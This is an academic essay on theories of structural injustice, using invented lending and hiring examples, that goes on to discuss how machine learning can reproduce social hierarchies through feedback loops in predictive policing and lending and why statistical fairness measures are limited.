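This reply depends mostly on the fact that structures consist of people, and it is not obvious that this is enough. Resentment is normally a response to someone's disregard, and Collins accepts that structures lack the kind of agency that regard for others requires. She therefore also offers the weaker position that a structure's culture and practices look a lot like a character, so contempt or disapproval could be fitting even if resentment isn't. This seems easier to defend, though it wouldn't show that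 people's resentment of patriarchy is fitting.

### Is resentment the right test?

In *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, Kirun Sankaran (2021) rejects the habit of judging everything by agents and their actions. The title alludes to a problem in physics. Physicists predict how a turbulent fluid will flow by using equations that treat it as continuous, rather than by adding up its molecules, even though it consists only of molecules. Sankaran argues that some morally important features of a society also appear only at a large scale. The evidence is historical examples in which people had the same kinds of motives under different institutions, with morally different outcomes.

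Sankaran is surely right that we can miss a great deal by looking at people one at a time. But someone who agrees with Anderson can accept this, use large-scale facts to find the harm, and then ask who should have prevented it. Even if similar motives led to a worse outcome in one society than in another, the worse outcome wasn't necessarily a wrong.

In a later reply to Estlund in *Ethics*, Sankaran and Jake Monaghan argue that his test, which Collins tries to pass, is the wrong one. They accept that resentment presupposes an agent, because it is closely tied to the mental states that lead people to act. But the point of the concept of structural injustice is that often no agent perpetrated the injustice, so it makes little sense to require that victims be able to resent one.

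Estlund had considered this move in the draft. He thought it would change the concept considerably, since people who complain of structural injustice usually mean that anger is fitting. He also couldn't see what would make the injustice wrong rather than bad if there were no culprits and anger wasn't fitting. He conceded that Rawls has the same difficulty, because Rawls thought a society's basic structure could be a moral wrong even if individuals acted fairly. The difficulty is therefore no greater for Young and Haslanger than for Rawls.

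Giving up resentment may also have practical drawbacks. Smyth (2021) argues in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* that Young's account of responsibility is unrealistic and less effective than it aims to be because it neglects the role of emotions in moral life. That might be a good reason to want resentment to be fitting, but it isn't evidence that resentment is fitting.

Estlund has since become more doubtful about wrongs without culprits. In an online talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?* (2025), he tried to explain why some structures seem wrong if they aren't. On his account, the usual examples closely resemble the results of somebody unfairly favouring one group, so people naturally ask who benefits, as if looking for a culprit. He compared this to feeling in danger on a ledge that one knows is safe.

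People's sense of structural grievance can mislead them. In his chapter in Browne and McKeown, Wolff discusses the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's account of working-class White supporters of Donald Trump, who felt that Black and Hispanic Americans and immigrants were getting unfair preference. That is also a complaint about structure, and Wolff is careful not to endorse it. But the comparison with the ledge assumes too much. People can dismiss their fear of a ledge after testing it and finding it safe, but no similar test has shown that wrongs always have culprits, which is the point in dispute.

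### Five lenders

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A town has five lenders, each with its own lawful and accurate credit model. Because the law caps interest rates, a lender makes only $100 on each loan that is repaid, and it loses $1,000 on each default. In one poor district, most people rent their homes and have irregular pay. The models correctly predict that one in ten of these tenants would default, but can't tell which ones. On 1,000 loans to them, a lender would make $90,000 from the 900 who repaid and lose $100,000 on the other 100. All five lenders therefore reject every tenant in this group, so none of them can borrow money for a car or a small business, though 90 per cent would have repaid it.

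The refusals have a structural cause. New managers with the same figures would also refuse, but they would lend if a public guarantee covered their losses. The case differs from Slice-and-Patch because any lender could help without the others, at an average loss of $10 a loan. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023) describes acts that make no difference because a similar act would have taken their place. One lender's refusals are a bit like this, since the other four would still refuse if it closed. But a lender that agreed to lend would make a large difference to its customers.

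A follower of Anderson would therefore start by asking whether a lender ought to accept the loss. If not, the culprit might be the legislature that capped interest without guaranteeing the loans, the regulator that checked each model separately without checking which applicants all five refused, or the officials who stopped the tenants' grandparents from buying homes. If none of these people did wrong, then on this view the tenants are unfortunate, and others may have a duty to help them, but they have not suffered an injustice. Estlund would presumably carry out the same search and tell the tenants to resent only the culprits he found.

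Collins could say that anger at the town's credit system is fitting. The anger would be addressed to lenders and regulators, and nobody would have to treat the clerk who sends the rejection letters as a wrongdoer. On Sankaran's approach, the problem is that every lender refuses. One rejection is usually a nuisance, but five cut a person off from credit, and no lender could discover this by examining its own model. Sankaran and Monaghan could call the situation unjust without deciding whether there is anyone to resent.

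As with Wolff's shopkeepers, both camps would still need to explain why this harm is an injustice. Hochan Kim, in *Two Kinds of Structural Injustice*, sets Estlund's puzzle aside and distinguishes structures that take away a group's freedom from structures that place it below other groups. Kim's first example is American men, who are about four times more likely than women to die by suicide, partly because norms of masculinity discourage them from seeking help. The second is Black women, who are 2.6 times more likely than White women to die of complications in pregnancy. Kim thinks both groups suffer structural injustice but only the second is oppressed. The tenants have lost some freedom. If people elsewhere in town use their loans to buy up the district and become the tenants' landlords, the lending also places the tenants below them.

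Suppose that the tenants became risky customers only because a flood destroyed their savings. The lenders' refusals would look the same. Estlund could say that this shows the pattern of refusals is not itself a wrong. But the flood only made the tenants poorer. The interest cap and the practice of lending only where it pays then turned their loss of savings into a loss of credit. Young similarly thought that much of the damage from Hurricane Katrina had social causes. Disasters as purely natural as Estlund's argument needs are probably rare, although he needs them to be possible only in principle.

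The remedy may not depend on who is right. A guarantee would cost about $10,000 for 1,000 loans, and the town would have good reason to pay for it even if the tenants were simply unlucky. But the dispute does affect how a lender can answer a complaint. If injustice requires a culprit, lenders and officials can answer the complaint completely by showing that they did nothing wrong. If it doesn't, showing this clears only them, and the tenants can still demand a different arrangement as a matter of justice.

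The guarantee is so cheap that anyone who knew about the problem and could pay for the guarantee, but didn't, would start to look like a wrongdoer. The two sides therefore disagree most clearly about the years before anyone compared the five lists of rejected applicants. Young would say that the tenants were suffering an injustice all along, while Anderson would call their situation a misfortune until somebody ought to have looked into it. The answer may affect whether the tenants can ask the town to make up for those years or only to let them borrow from now on.

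## Pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice

In the lending example, the town could have compared its five lists of rejected applicants at any time, and it could easily have afforded the guarantee. Other harms may be impossible to predict, or too large for anyone to fix. McKeown thinks Young lost sight of this difference and treated injustices that powerful people could have prevented as if nobody could have. Her chapter in Browne and McKeown, an edited extract from her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), sorts structural injustices by what powerful agents want, what they can foresee and what they could do.

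### Where a landlord's power comes from

McKeown objects to the idea that structures exist only in action, and she extends this objection from landlords to employers. A boss can fire an employee because an organisation has already given the boss that power. The employee takes this power into account from the first day, so the habits the two later develop can't have created it. Positions also come with interests. A landlord has an interest in high rents because he is a landlord, whatever his personality. McKeown thinks a theory in which structure is only people following rules can't explain these interests, or why structures sometimes last for centuries and sometimes collapse.

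She takes her alternative from the sociologist Margaret Archer, who treats structure and action as separate things that affect each other over time. At time T1, people inherit a structure, such as a set of property laws and a stock of housing, which gives them different resources and interests. Between T2 and T3, they act within it, some trying to preserve it and others to change it. By T4, their conflicts and compromises have produced a new structure, often one that nobody wanted, and the cycle starts again. People have choices throughout, but some choices have worse consequences for them than others. A landlord who campaigns for lower rents may lose money. If Sandy campaigns for them, she may get a bad reference when she needs a good one.

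Archer's theory lacks an analysis of power, so McKeown adds one from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. His example is a teacher who grades students. The teacher has this power only because parents, universities and employers take grades seriously. Wartenberg calls these third parties and their coordinated behaviour a "social alignment". The alignment also limits the teacher, since parents and universities expect grades to mean something. A landlord's power to evict similarly depends on courts and police. Tenants who can't persuade a landlord can therefore try to persuade the people who back him. They can also organise against him, as workers do in a trade union, or press the state for public housing so that they need him less.

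Some of McKeown's readers doubt that she needs to separate people from structures so sharply. In a review of Browne and McKeown, the philosopher Tamara Jugov doubts that using Giddens's theory committed Young to treating people and structures as the same thing. Jugov notes that Young and Haslanger also thought structures make some choices harder without determining what people do. The political theorist Mara Marin argues that unjust structures partly make people the agents they are, and that this is why people have the power to transform structures. McKeown's typology probably doesn't depend on who is right, because even someone who agreed with Giddens could ask whether a legislature could have prevented Sandy's eviction.

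### The three types

Each type is a set of answers to three questions.

| Type | Do powerful agents intend the injustice? | Is it foreseeable? | Can anyone remedy it? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No, it would take wholesale social change | Climate change, perhaps |
| Avoidable | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, but those who can fail to do so | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Yes, because they benefit from it | Yes | Yes, but those who can keep it going instead | Sweatshop labour |

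Young described the housing shortage as if it were a pure structural injustice. McKeown calls it avoidable, drawing on *Evicted* (2016), the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 10 per cent of tenants. A programme that gave families legal aid in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. Desmond also proposes housing vouchers for all low-income families. McKeown concludes that solutions exist and only political will is lacking.

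This evidence is good but doesn't fully cover Sandy's case. McKeown gives no figure for similar families without legal aid, and legal aid wouldn't find Sandy an apartment near the mall. Some of the voucher money might go to higher rents if nobody built more homes. Still, an injustice can be avoidable even if no single measure would end it, and a government that can build homes as well as pay for them has many options.

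Sweatshops are McKeown's example of a deliberate structural injustice. Multinational clothing companies want cheap labour because it raises their profits. McKeown says they keep it cheap by lobbying governments, setting the industry's standards themselves, adopting lax codes of conduct and manipulating consumers. States, police forces, international lenders and shoppers form the alignment that supports them. McKeown argues that trying to keep an injustice going can deserve blame even when the attempt fails, in reply to the possible objection that Archer's theory makes "deliberate" the wrong word because companies rarely get exactly the result they want.

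She doubts that any structural injustice is pure, and considers only climate change as a candidate. Governments and companies could clearly do much more about it, and some may have kept fossil fuels in use for their own gain. But she thinks tackling it arguably means abolishing capitalism, which depends on endless growth, and no agent can do that alone. Many economists would dispute this. Even if she is right, climate change doesn't fit her definition of pure, because scientists have foreseen it for decades.

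Climate change may be foreseeable, largely unintended and beyond any particular agent's power to remedy, and none of the three types covers that combination. Nor do they cover a harm that nobody could have foreseen but that one company could easily fix once it came to light. McKeown's three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers. Two are impossible, since nobody can intend what they can't foresee, but that still leaves six. Her questions are therefore more useful than her list of types.

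### Intention, luck and the missing definition

The philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi admires McKeown's book but thinks it leaves two of its main ideas unexplained, including injustice itself. In *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) points out that McKeown describes injustice as making groups vulnerable to domination or oppression without saying enough about what they are vulnerable to, who dominates them or who decides that a group is oppressed. McKeown also follows Young in connecting oppression with unfulfilled potential. Bufacchi objects that injustice would then be everywhere, since he has never met anyone who has fulfilled their potential.

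Answering the three questions doesn't establish whether a harm is an injustice. The harm to Wolff's shopkeepers was presumably foreseeable, and perhaps avoidable, but that doesn't make it unjust.

The other unexplained idea is intention. Bufacchi refers to the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally. Someone who carries out a plan knowing it will have a bad side effect causes that side effect intentionally, but doesn't intend it. Suppose a clothing company lobbies against a higher minimum wage, knowing that some workers' children will go hungry. It intends the low wages, because they save it money, but not the hunger, which doesn't benefit it. McKeown defines deliberate structural injustice as having unjust outcomes that "are intended", so whether this case qualifies depends on whether one counts the low wages or the hunger as the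 injustice.

Bufacchi also worries that including intention returns the theory to ordinary personal wrongdoing, which the word "structural" was meant to avoid. According to Bulgan and Gentile, Marin and Rossella De Bernardi raised similar doubts in a symposium on McKeown's book. McKeown has a reasonable answer in Wartenberg's work. Unlike a robber, who needs only a victim, a clothing company can't keep wages low across a whole country without help from governments, competitors and customers. The company's power to do harm is therefore structural even if its conduct is deliberate.

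Bufacchi also distinguishes power from luck, following the political scientist Keith Dowding. A landlord who profits from a housing shortage may just be lucky. On Dowding's account, he exercises power if he deliberately changes other people's incentives, for instance by evicting tenants who join a tenants' association to deter the rest from joining. And if the tenants can't end the shortage themselves, that doesn't mean some landlord can.

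### Harms that nobody can trace

Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, has a much narrower idea of structural injustice. Young remarks that nobody can trace structural harms to particular actions, and Browne's chapter in Browne and McKeown suggests making this part of the definition. On this definition, human trafficking is not structural, though other writers count it as such, because traffickers are identifiable wrongdoers even if poverty drives people to them. Trafficking instead belongs under the liability model, which assigns responsibility by tracing a harm to the agent at fault.

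Browne's example of what remains is Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs because she has to commute to a job in the centre. She adds slightly to the competition for homes in a city where some people sleep on the street. But poverty, illness, bad schools and abusive relationships also contribute to homelessness, and nobody could work out what Rosa's lease contributed to any particular case.

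The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks that people can still be at fault for such contributions. He imagines a torture machine connected to fifty million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to the victim's pain, but together they cause agony. He thinks anyone who knows this and doesn't care treats the victim as an inferior. Browne answers that the machine is a poor model of Rosa's case, because every switch is wired to the victim and the householders could get together and rewire the machine, while no such direct connection links Rosa's house to a person sleeping on the street.

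Browne uses climate change to show how a harm can change category as knowledge improves. Fifty years ago, she argues, people could not have known that they were changing the climate. Scientists later traced the damage, so some of the actions behind it became moral failings, and campaigners can press governments to make them illegal. Harms can also change category by becoming harder to trace, for instance when organisations hand decisions to neural networks whose workings nobody can follow. Browne accepts that some harms may never become traceable and wants governments to address them anyway.

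McKeown calls the sweatshop system a structural injustice and blames the companies that maintain it. Browne would presumably treat the companies' lobbying as a fault and reserve the word "structural" for harms that nobody can trace. On Browne's view, oddly, a harm can stop being structural because someone publishes a study, even though the laws, prices and habits behind it stay the same. She could reply that the category is meant to guide politics, since it makes no sense to look for culprits when nobody can find them. That's fair, but it means that "structural" partly describes the available evidence.

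Nuti, in another chapter of Browne and McKeown, sorts structural injustices by their history. The law once openly excluded women and gay people as groups, and old stereotypes still exclude them in other ways. Homeless veterans have no comparable history. Their situation results from many decisions and procedures that are not unjust on their own, such as slow procedures for claiming benefits. Nuti puts nations in a separate category because many would still matter to their members even if the injustices against them ended. The categories lie on a spectrum. African Americans, for example, share features with both women and nations.

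This typology is compatible with McKeown's and can help in choosing a remedy. A hiring model that penalises career gaps could hurt both a mother who stayed home with her children and a veteran who spent two years recovering from war. Removing the penalty would help both, but only the mother also faces the old belief that women belong at home, and Nuti would want a remedy to address that belief too.

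### Are the harms of AI benchmarks avoidable?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, consisting of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers advertise their scores, and websites rank the systems on leaderboards. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that this competition involves all of Young's five faces of oppression except violence. Most popular benchmarks for language models, for example, measure performance in English only. Researchers who work on less widely supported languages therefore get little recognition, and companies have little reason to pay for data in those languages. Labs without enough money for computing power can hardly compete. Many of the tests are also poorly designed. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a disputed definition of what they were supposed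 to measure or gave no definition.

They classify these harms as avoidable. They admit that benchmarking has the "hallmarks" of a pure structural injustice, because no single lab created the race and most researchers take part in good faith. But the harms are now foreseeable, and the most influential companies continue to benefit from a system they could change.

Branford and Kraft have good support for their claim about foresight, since critics have been publishing these complaints for years. Intention is more complicated, because identifiable people were behind two of their examples. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. The two organizations agreed to keep the partnership secret until the release of o3, a model OpenAI announced at the end of 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.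 The other example is Llama 4, a family of models Meta released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Browne would presumably call these ordinary faults. They don't make the wider harms deliberate in McKeown's sense, because a company that inflates its scores wants to beat its rivals, and gains nothing from holding back research on Swahili.

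The argument is weakest on remedy. Branford and Kraft say that influential players have "a real capacity" to change the system, but they don't name a company that could do it alone or consider what would happen to one that tried. A lab that stopped publishing scores might lose customers to labs that kept publishing them. Dowding's warning applies, since the big labs could be profiting from a system they can't change. Branford and Kraft also say that benchmarks have no better alternative so far, and that a real solution would mean transforming who has the authority to evaluate AI and what evaluation is for. This sounds a lot like the wholesale change that McKeown associates with pure structural injustice.

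It would be better to classify the harms of benchmarking separately, and Branford and Kraft themselves say that benchmarking is difficult to categorise as a whole. Some of the harms are avoidable. OpenAI and Epoch AI could have disclosed the funding from the start, and a few rich labs could pay for good tests in many more languages and publicise the results as much as their English scores. The pressure to compete for the top score may be unavoidable, at least for any one lab, because it continues when one competitor drops out, as does the wider race to build advanced AI.

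### One hiring model at three points in time

An invented example makes it easier to compare McKeown with Browne. Suppose a vendor sells hundreds of employers a hiring model that, like the one in Smart and Kasirzadeh's example, marks applicants down for career gaps. Among the applicants, 40 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have a gap. The model forwards 30 per cent of qualified applicants without a gap to a recruiter, but only 10 per cent of equally qualified applicants with one. It therefore forwards 220 of every 1,000 qualified women (180 of the 600 without a gap and 40 of the 400 with one) and 280 of every 1,000 qualified men. If it ignored gaps, it would forward 300 of each.

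Even before anyone has compared these numbers, McKeown would probably call the harm avoidable. It looks pure because the vendor doesn't intend it and hasn't foreseen it, but her definition of pure injustice requires that the harm be unforeseeable. A vendor that had read about the hospital software could have thought of checking, and it could also remove the penalty. If the harm truly had been unforeseeable, it would fall into one of the gaps between her types, because it would still be easy to fix.

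For Browne, it matters whether anyone could have connected the penalty with the rejections, and a simple comparison of men and women would have shown the connection. The harm was therefore traceable even though nobody had traced it, which makes the vendor more like Sangiovanni's householders than like people who burned coal before anyone could know its effect on the climate. On a strict reading of Browne, only the reasons so many women have career gaps would be structural, such as the low pay and lack of childcare that led Lisa to quit.

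Researchers then publish the comparison, and the vendor does nothing. With access to the vendor's records, the researchers could rerun the model without the penalty and identify the 80 women and 20 men, out of these 2,000 applicants, whom the penalty kept from reaching a recruiter. Nobody could identify the people affected by Rosa's lease in a similar way.

McKeown would now readily call the harm avoidable. Wartenberg's account also suggests that employers could put pressure on the vendor, because its power over applicants depends on employers buying its scores. A few large customers could probably get the penalty removed by threatening to leave. A rejected applicant has much less influence, and may not want a reputation for complaining while she is looking for work.

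For Browne, the penalty is now clearly a matter of fault. It amounts to indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a particular group. The lack of childcare stays structural as long as nobody can trace it to particular agents. McKeown might well call this lack avoidable too, because a government could pay for nurseries.

**After lobbying.** Finally, the vendor persuades the legislature to exempt career-gap penalties from discrimination law. McKeown would most likely call the injustice deliberate, since a powerful agent is now working to preserve it and gains from doing so. But the vendor may only want to avoid the expense of rebuilding its model, and may have no objection to a world in which no woman had a career gap. In Bratman's terms, it would then knowingly bring about the rejections without intending them. The vendor makes no money from turning women away,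 unlike a clothing company whose profits depend on its workers' low wages. An employer that lobbied for the exemption so that it could later hire the rejected mothers at lower wages would be a much clearer case of deliberate injustice. The vendor is morally responsible either way on McKeown's account, which holds powerful agents responsible for avoidable injustices as well as deliberate ones.

Browne could say that the vendor is still morally at fault despite escaping legal liability, but she accepts that judgements of fault vary with a society's laws and moral norms. If the exemption lasted long enough, people might come to see the penalty as a normal part of hiring. The harm would then be easy to trace but widely accepted, and it isn't clear what Browne would call it. McKeown's questions are less affected by the exemption, because a new law doesn't change what the vendor knows or could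 do.

The vendor might later replace its scoring formula with a large neural network in which nobody can find the penalty. This would be the kind of reversal Browne describes, though probably only a partial one, because an auditor could still send the network a thousand pairs of applications, identical except for a two-year gap, and count how often the gap changed the result.

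## How machine learning can reproduce social hierarchies

A hiring model that penalises career gaps can also lengthen them. Suppose Lisa, who quit her job because Larry earned more, looks for work again after two years. The model gives her a low score because of the gap, so no recruiter sees her application and she stays at home for a third year. When she applies again, her score is even lower because her gap is longer.

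Machine learning can reproduce social hierarchies through a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or the society that its later outputs depend on. The loop starts in an unequal society, where women earn less than men and many parents can't afford childcare. In employers' records, people with career gaps rarely got hired. A vendor trains a model on these records, the model associates gaps with rejection, and employers act on its scores. Some of the applicants they reject use up their savings or fall behind in their field, and others give up looking. The employers' new records, which may be as accurate as the old ones, include even fewer successful applicants with gaps, and the vendor uses them to train the next version.

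*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what a decision changes. A decision may change which data an organization collects. An employer finds out how well an applicant works only if it hires her, so if a model wrongly leads it to reject her, its records will never reveal the mistake. A decision may also change what people do. Speech-recognition products tend to work badly for non-native speakers, and some of them stop using the products, so the company collects even less of the speech it needs to improve them. Or a decision may change what people have. A lender that considers a borrower risky may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

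These loops need different remedies. An employer could learn more by hiring a few applicants the model rates poorly. Better data wouldn't help the borrower, because they would correctly record a default that the lender helped to cause.

Feedback loops can also reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, but the error almost disappeared as the system recorded what people clicked on.

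### Two districts with the same crime rate

Predictive policing software uses past crime data to suggest where police should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple mathematical model of such software. In the model, one officer covers two districts and visits one each day, chosen at random, with each district's chance of a visit proportional to its recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the records.

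Suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime, but Eastside has 60 past records and Westside has 40, perhaps because police used to patrol Eastside more. On any day, the officer has a one in ten chance of finding a crime in whichever district he visits. If he divides his time in proportion to the records, over 100 days he can expect to spend 60 in Eastside and find six crimes, and to spend 40 in Westside and find four. The records would then be 66 and 44, so Eastside's share would still be 60 per cent. After 1,000 days, they would be about 120 and 80. The police would have twice as many records as at the start but be no closer to discovering that the districts have the same amount of crime.

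Luck can move the share up or down, especially early on. Ensign and colleagues show that the share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the numbers from zero to one. With these starting records, the average is 60 per cent, and the share usually settles between about 50 and 70 per cent. The old records determine this distribution, and the true crime rates don't affect it as long as they are equal.

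Now suppose the officer always goes to the district with more records. He finds about ten crimes in Eastside every 100 days and none in Westside, where he never goes. Eastside's share of the records rises to 64 per cent after 100 days, 80 per cent after 1,000 and 96 per cent after 10,000, and keeps approaching 100. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, worked somewhat like this, because officers went each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime rates.

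Dividing patrols between districts in proportion to recorded crime can still greatly exaggerate a small difference between them. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second will eventually get all the patrols. Including crimes that residents report makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes the officer finds. If he spends 60 per cent of his time in Eastside, the police discard 60 per cent of the crimes he finds there and 40 per cent of those he finds in Westside. Of the six and four crimes found in the first 100 days, they would keep an average of 2.4 from each district. Because the same number is added for each district, the shares gradually move towards 50 per cent. When they applied this correction to a simulation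 of PredPol with data from Oakland, California, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

The correction assumes that an hour of patrol uncovers crime at the true rate everywhere. If officers in Eastside search people they would leave alone in Westside, the police will record more crime there per visit, and discarding records in proportion to visits won't fix that. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

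### Los Angeles, Baltimore and the bail courts

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty small target areas. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose the areas, and the officers didn't know which. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

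This is evidence against the idea that such software always makes policing more discriminatory, but it is weaker evidence against the feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report, rather than crimes that officers discover on patrol. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were already biased, and they are more pessimistic about programs that use arrest data. And because the two kinds of day alternated in the same streets, any gradual change in the records could have affected both.

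*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing in Baltimore with the older practice of sending officers to places with a lot of past crime. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, fairer, but its bias grew faster, so it might be less fair in the long run. In some simulations, the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance it starts with, which may not match the existing racial hierarchy.

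Machine learning may often reproduce social hierarchies. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that crime predictions in the United States were often many times higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly White. This doesn't establish that a feedback loop between policing and crime data caused the difference, since the neighbourhoods could also have had different crime rates.

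Algorithms could even reduce racial disparities. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that following an algorithm's predictions could let courts jail fewer people and reduce these disparities without increasing crime. But this was a simulation using past cases, and real judges don't simply follow predictions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a system in which judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in borderline cases, possibly because judges expected less blame if a defendant they released then committed a violent crime. The same prediction could therefore have different effects depending on the advice that comes with it.

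### Predictions that come true

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, express the idea in a formula:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use the model, and Risk for the model's average error on those data. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed. In this formula the data depend on θ, so a company can reduce its error either by predicting people better or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

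Suppose 5 per cent of a town's borrowers would default even at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. If a lender predicts that 20 per cent will default, 15 per cent do. It retrains its model and predicts 15 per cent, and 12.5 per cent default. Eventually it predicts 10 per cent, and 10 per cent default. The lender then has no reason to change its model, although the higher interest causes half of the defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model "performatively stable" and compare it to an echo chamber. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events are always possible but often undesirable. The accuracy of a lender's predictions therefore doesn't refute the charge that it keeps people poor.

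Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, modeled how lending decisions could change the gap between two groups of mortgage applicants. Each applicant has some probability of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose probability is above a threshold, regardless of group. Borrowers who pay on time build up credit and wealth, which makes them more likely to pay on time again. Those who pay late become less likely to pay on time in the future. Rejected applicants keep the same probability as before.

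Suppose that paying on time raises a borrower's probability of paying on time in future by one percentage point, and paying late lowers it by two. A loan raises the probability of a borrower who starts at 90 per cent by 0.7 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), but lowers that of a borrower who starts at 60 per cent by 0.2 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). Zhang and Hosoi prove that if the advantaged group is ahead throughout the range, and nobody is near the top or bottom of the scale, no single threshold will let the disadvantaged group catch up. The lender can keep the gap from growing only by holding back the advantaged group, which does not help the disadvantaged group.

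They compared changing the threshold with two interventions outside the algorithm: reducing the late-payment penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. If the penalty in the example fell from two points to half a point for everyone, the borrower at 60 per cent would gain 0.4 of a point instead of losing 0.2. The borrower at 90 per cent would still gain more, but she would soon reach 100 per cent and could rise no further.

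Zhang and Hosoi also ran the model on risk estimates for Black and White applicants in Massachusetts. When the penalty was smaller than the reward, both groups moved towards being certain to repay, and the gap closed without further help. When the penalty was larger, the best policy was to cut it sharply for everyone, which benefited both groups. With a smaller budget, the best policy depended on how much the policymaker valued equality. In practice, credit agencies could reduce the penalty by treating a single late payment more leniently, or lenders could let borrowers postpone payments, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

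The gap closes in this model partly because nobody can be more than 100 per cent likely to pay. Wealth has no such limit, so a reform that led both groups to repay reliably could still leave one much richer than the other. Even so, the model gives a good reason to consider more than the threshold, the part of the system that engineers control most easily.

### Fair by the numbers

Engineers often test a model's fairness with a statistical measure, and a common one is calibration within groups. A score is calibrated if, in each group, the share of people with that score who turn out as predicted equals the score. If a calibrated model gives some loan applicants a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 90 per cent of those applicants in each group will repay.

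A perfectly calibrated model can widen the wealth gap between two groups. Suppose a model predicts how likely home loan applicants are to repay, and 100 people apply from a richer group and 100 from a poorer one. In the richer group, 80 people score 90 per cent and 20 score 50 per cent. In the poorer group, 30 score 90 per cent and 70 score 50 per cent. The lender approves everyone who scores 90 per cent, so 72 borrowers in the richer group repay their loans (90 per cent of 80), and 27 in the poorer group. If each borrower who repays ends up $50,000 wealthier and nobody else's wealth changes, the average gain is $36,000 per person in the richer group and $13,500 in the poorer one, so the gap grows by $22,500 per person.

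Another measure, "equality of opportunity", requires the lender to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The lender approves 72 of the 82 such people in the richer group (88 per cent) but only 27 of the 62 in the poorer group (44 per cent). To equalise these shares, it would have to lend to about 55 more people in the poorer group, all with a score of 50, and about 27 of them would default. If a default ruins a family's credit for years, this correction might harm many of the people it was meant to help.

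A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as White people (Kasirzadeh, 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*). The program's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated.

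Kasirzadeh thinks both sides had too narrow an idea of justice. She argues that most fairness measures concern how something is distributed, such as loans or accurate predictions, and leave out the power relations that make people need it. Her example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have driven up housing costs. When her landlord evicts her, she applies for a loan through an algorithm that satisfies equality of opportunity, and receives the maximum amount. She still cannot afford the rents, so she will probably build up debt and end up worse off, while the company advertises its commitment to social justice.

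Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, define AI bias as what happens when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. This bias can enter before an algorithm exists, when people choose which problem to solve. For example, American research funding per patient is 3.4 times higher for cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, than for sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. A model that predicted complications of cystic fibrosis equally well for every race would satisfy the usual measures of fairness, but it could still widen the health gap between Black and White people if nobody built one for sickle cell anaemia.

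Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that software used in schools can predict "ability" equally well for every group even if no one has asked whether its definition of ability is good.

Mandy's case shows that a system can satisfy a fairness measure and still be unjust. It doesn't show that the measure made her situation worse, since without the loan she might have become homeless immediately. Kasirzadeh says that distribution still matters, and fairness measures are useful for finding problems such as the bias in the hospital software.

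### What language models do with a name

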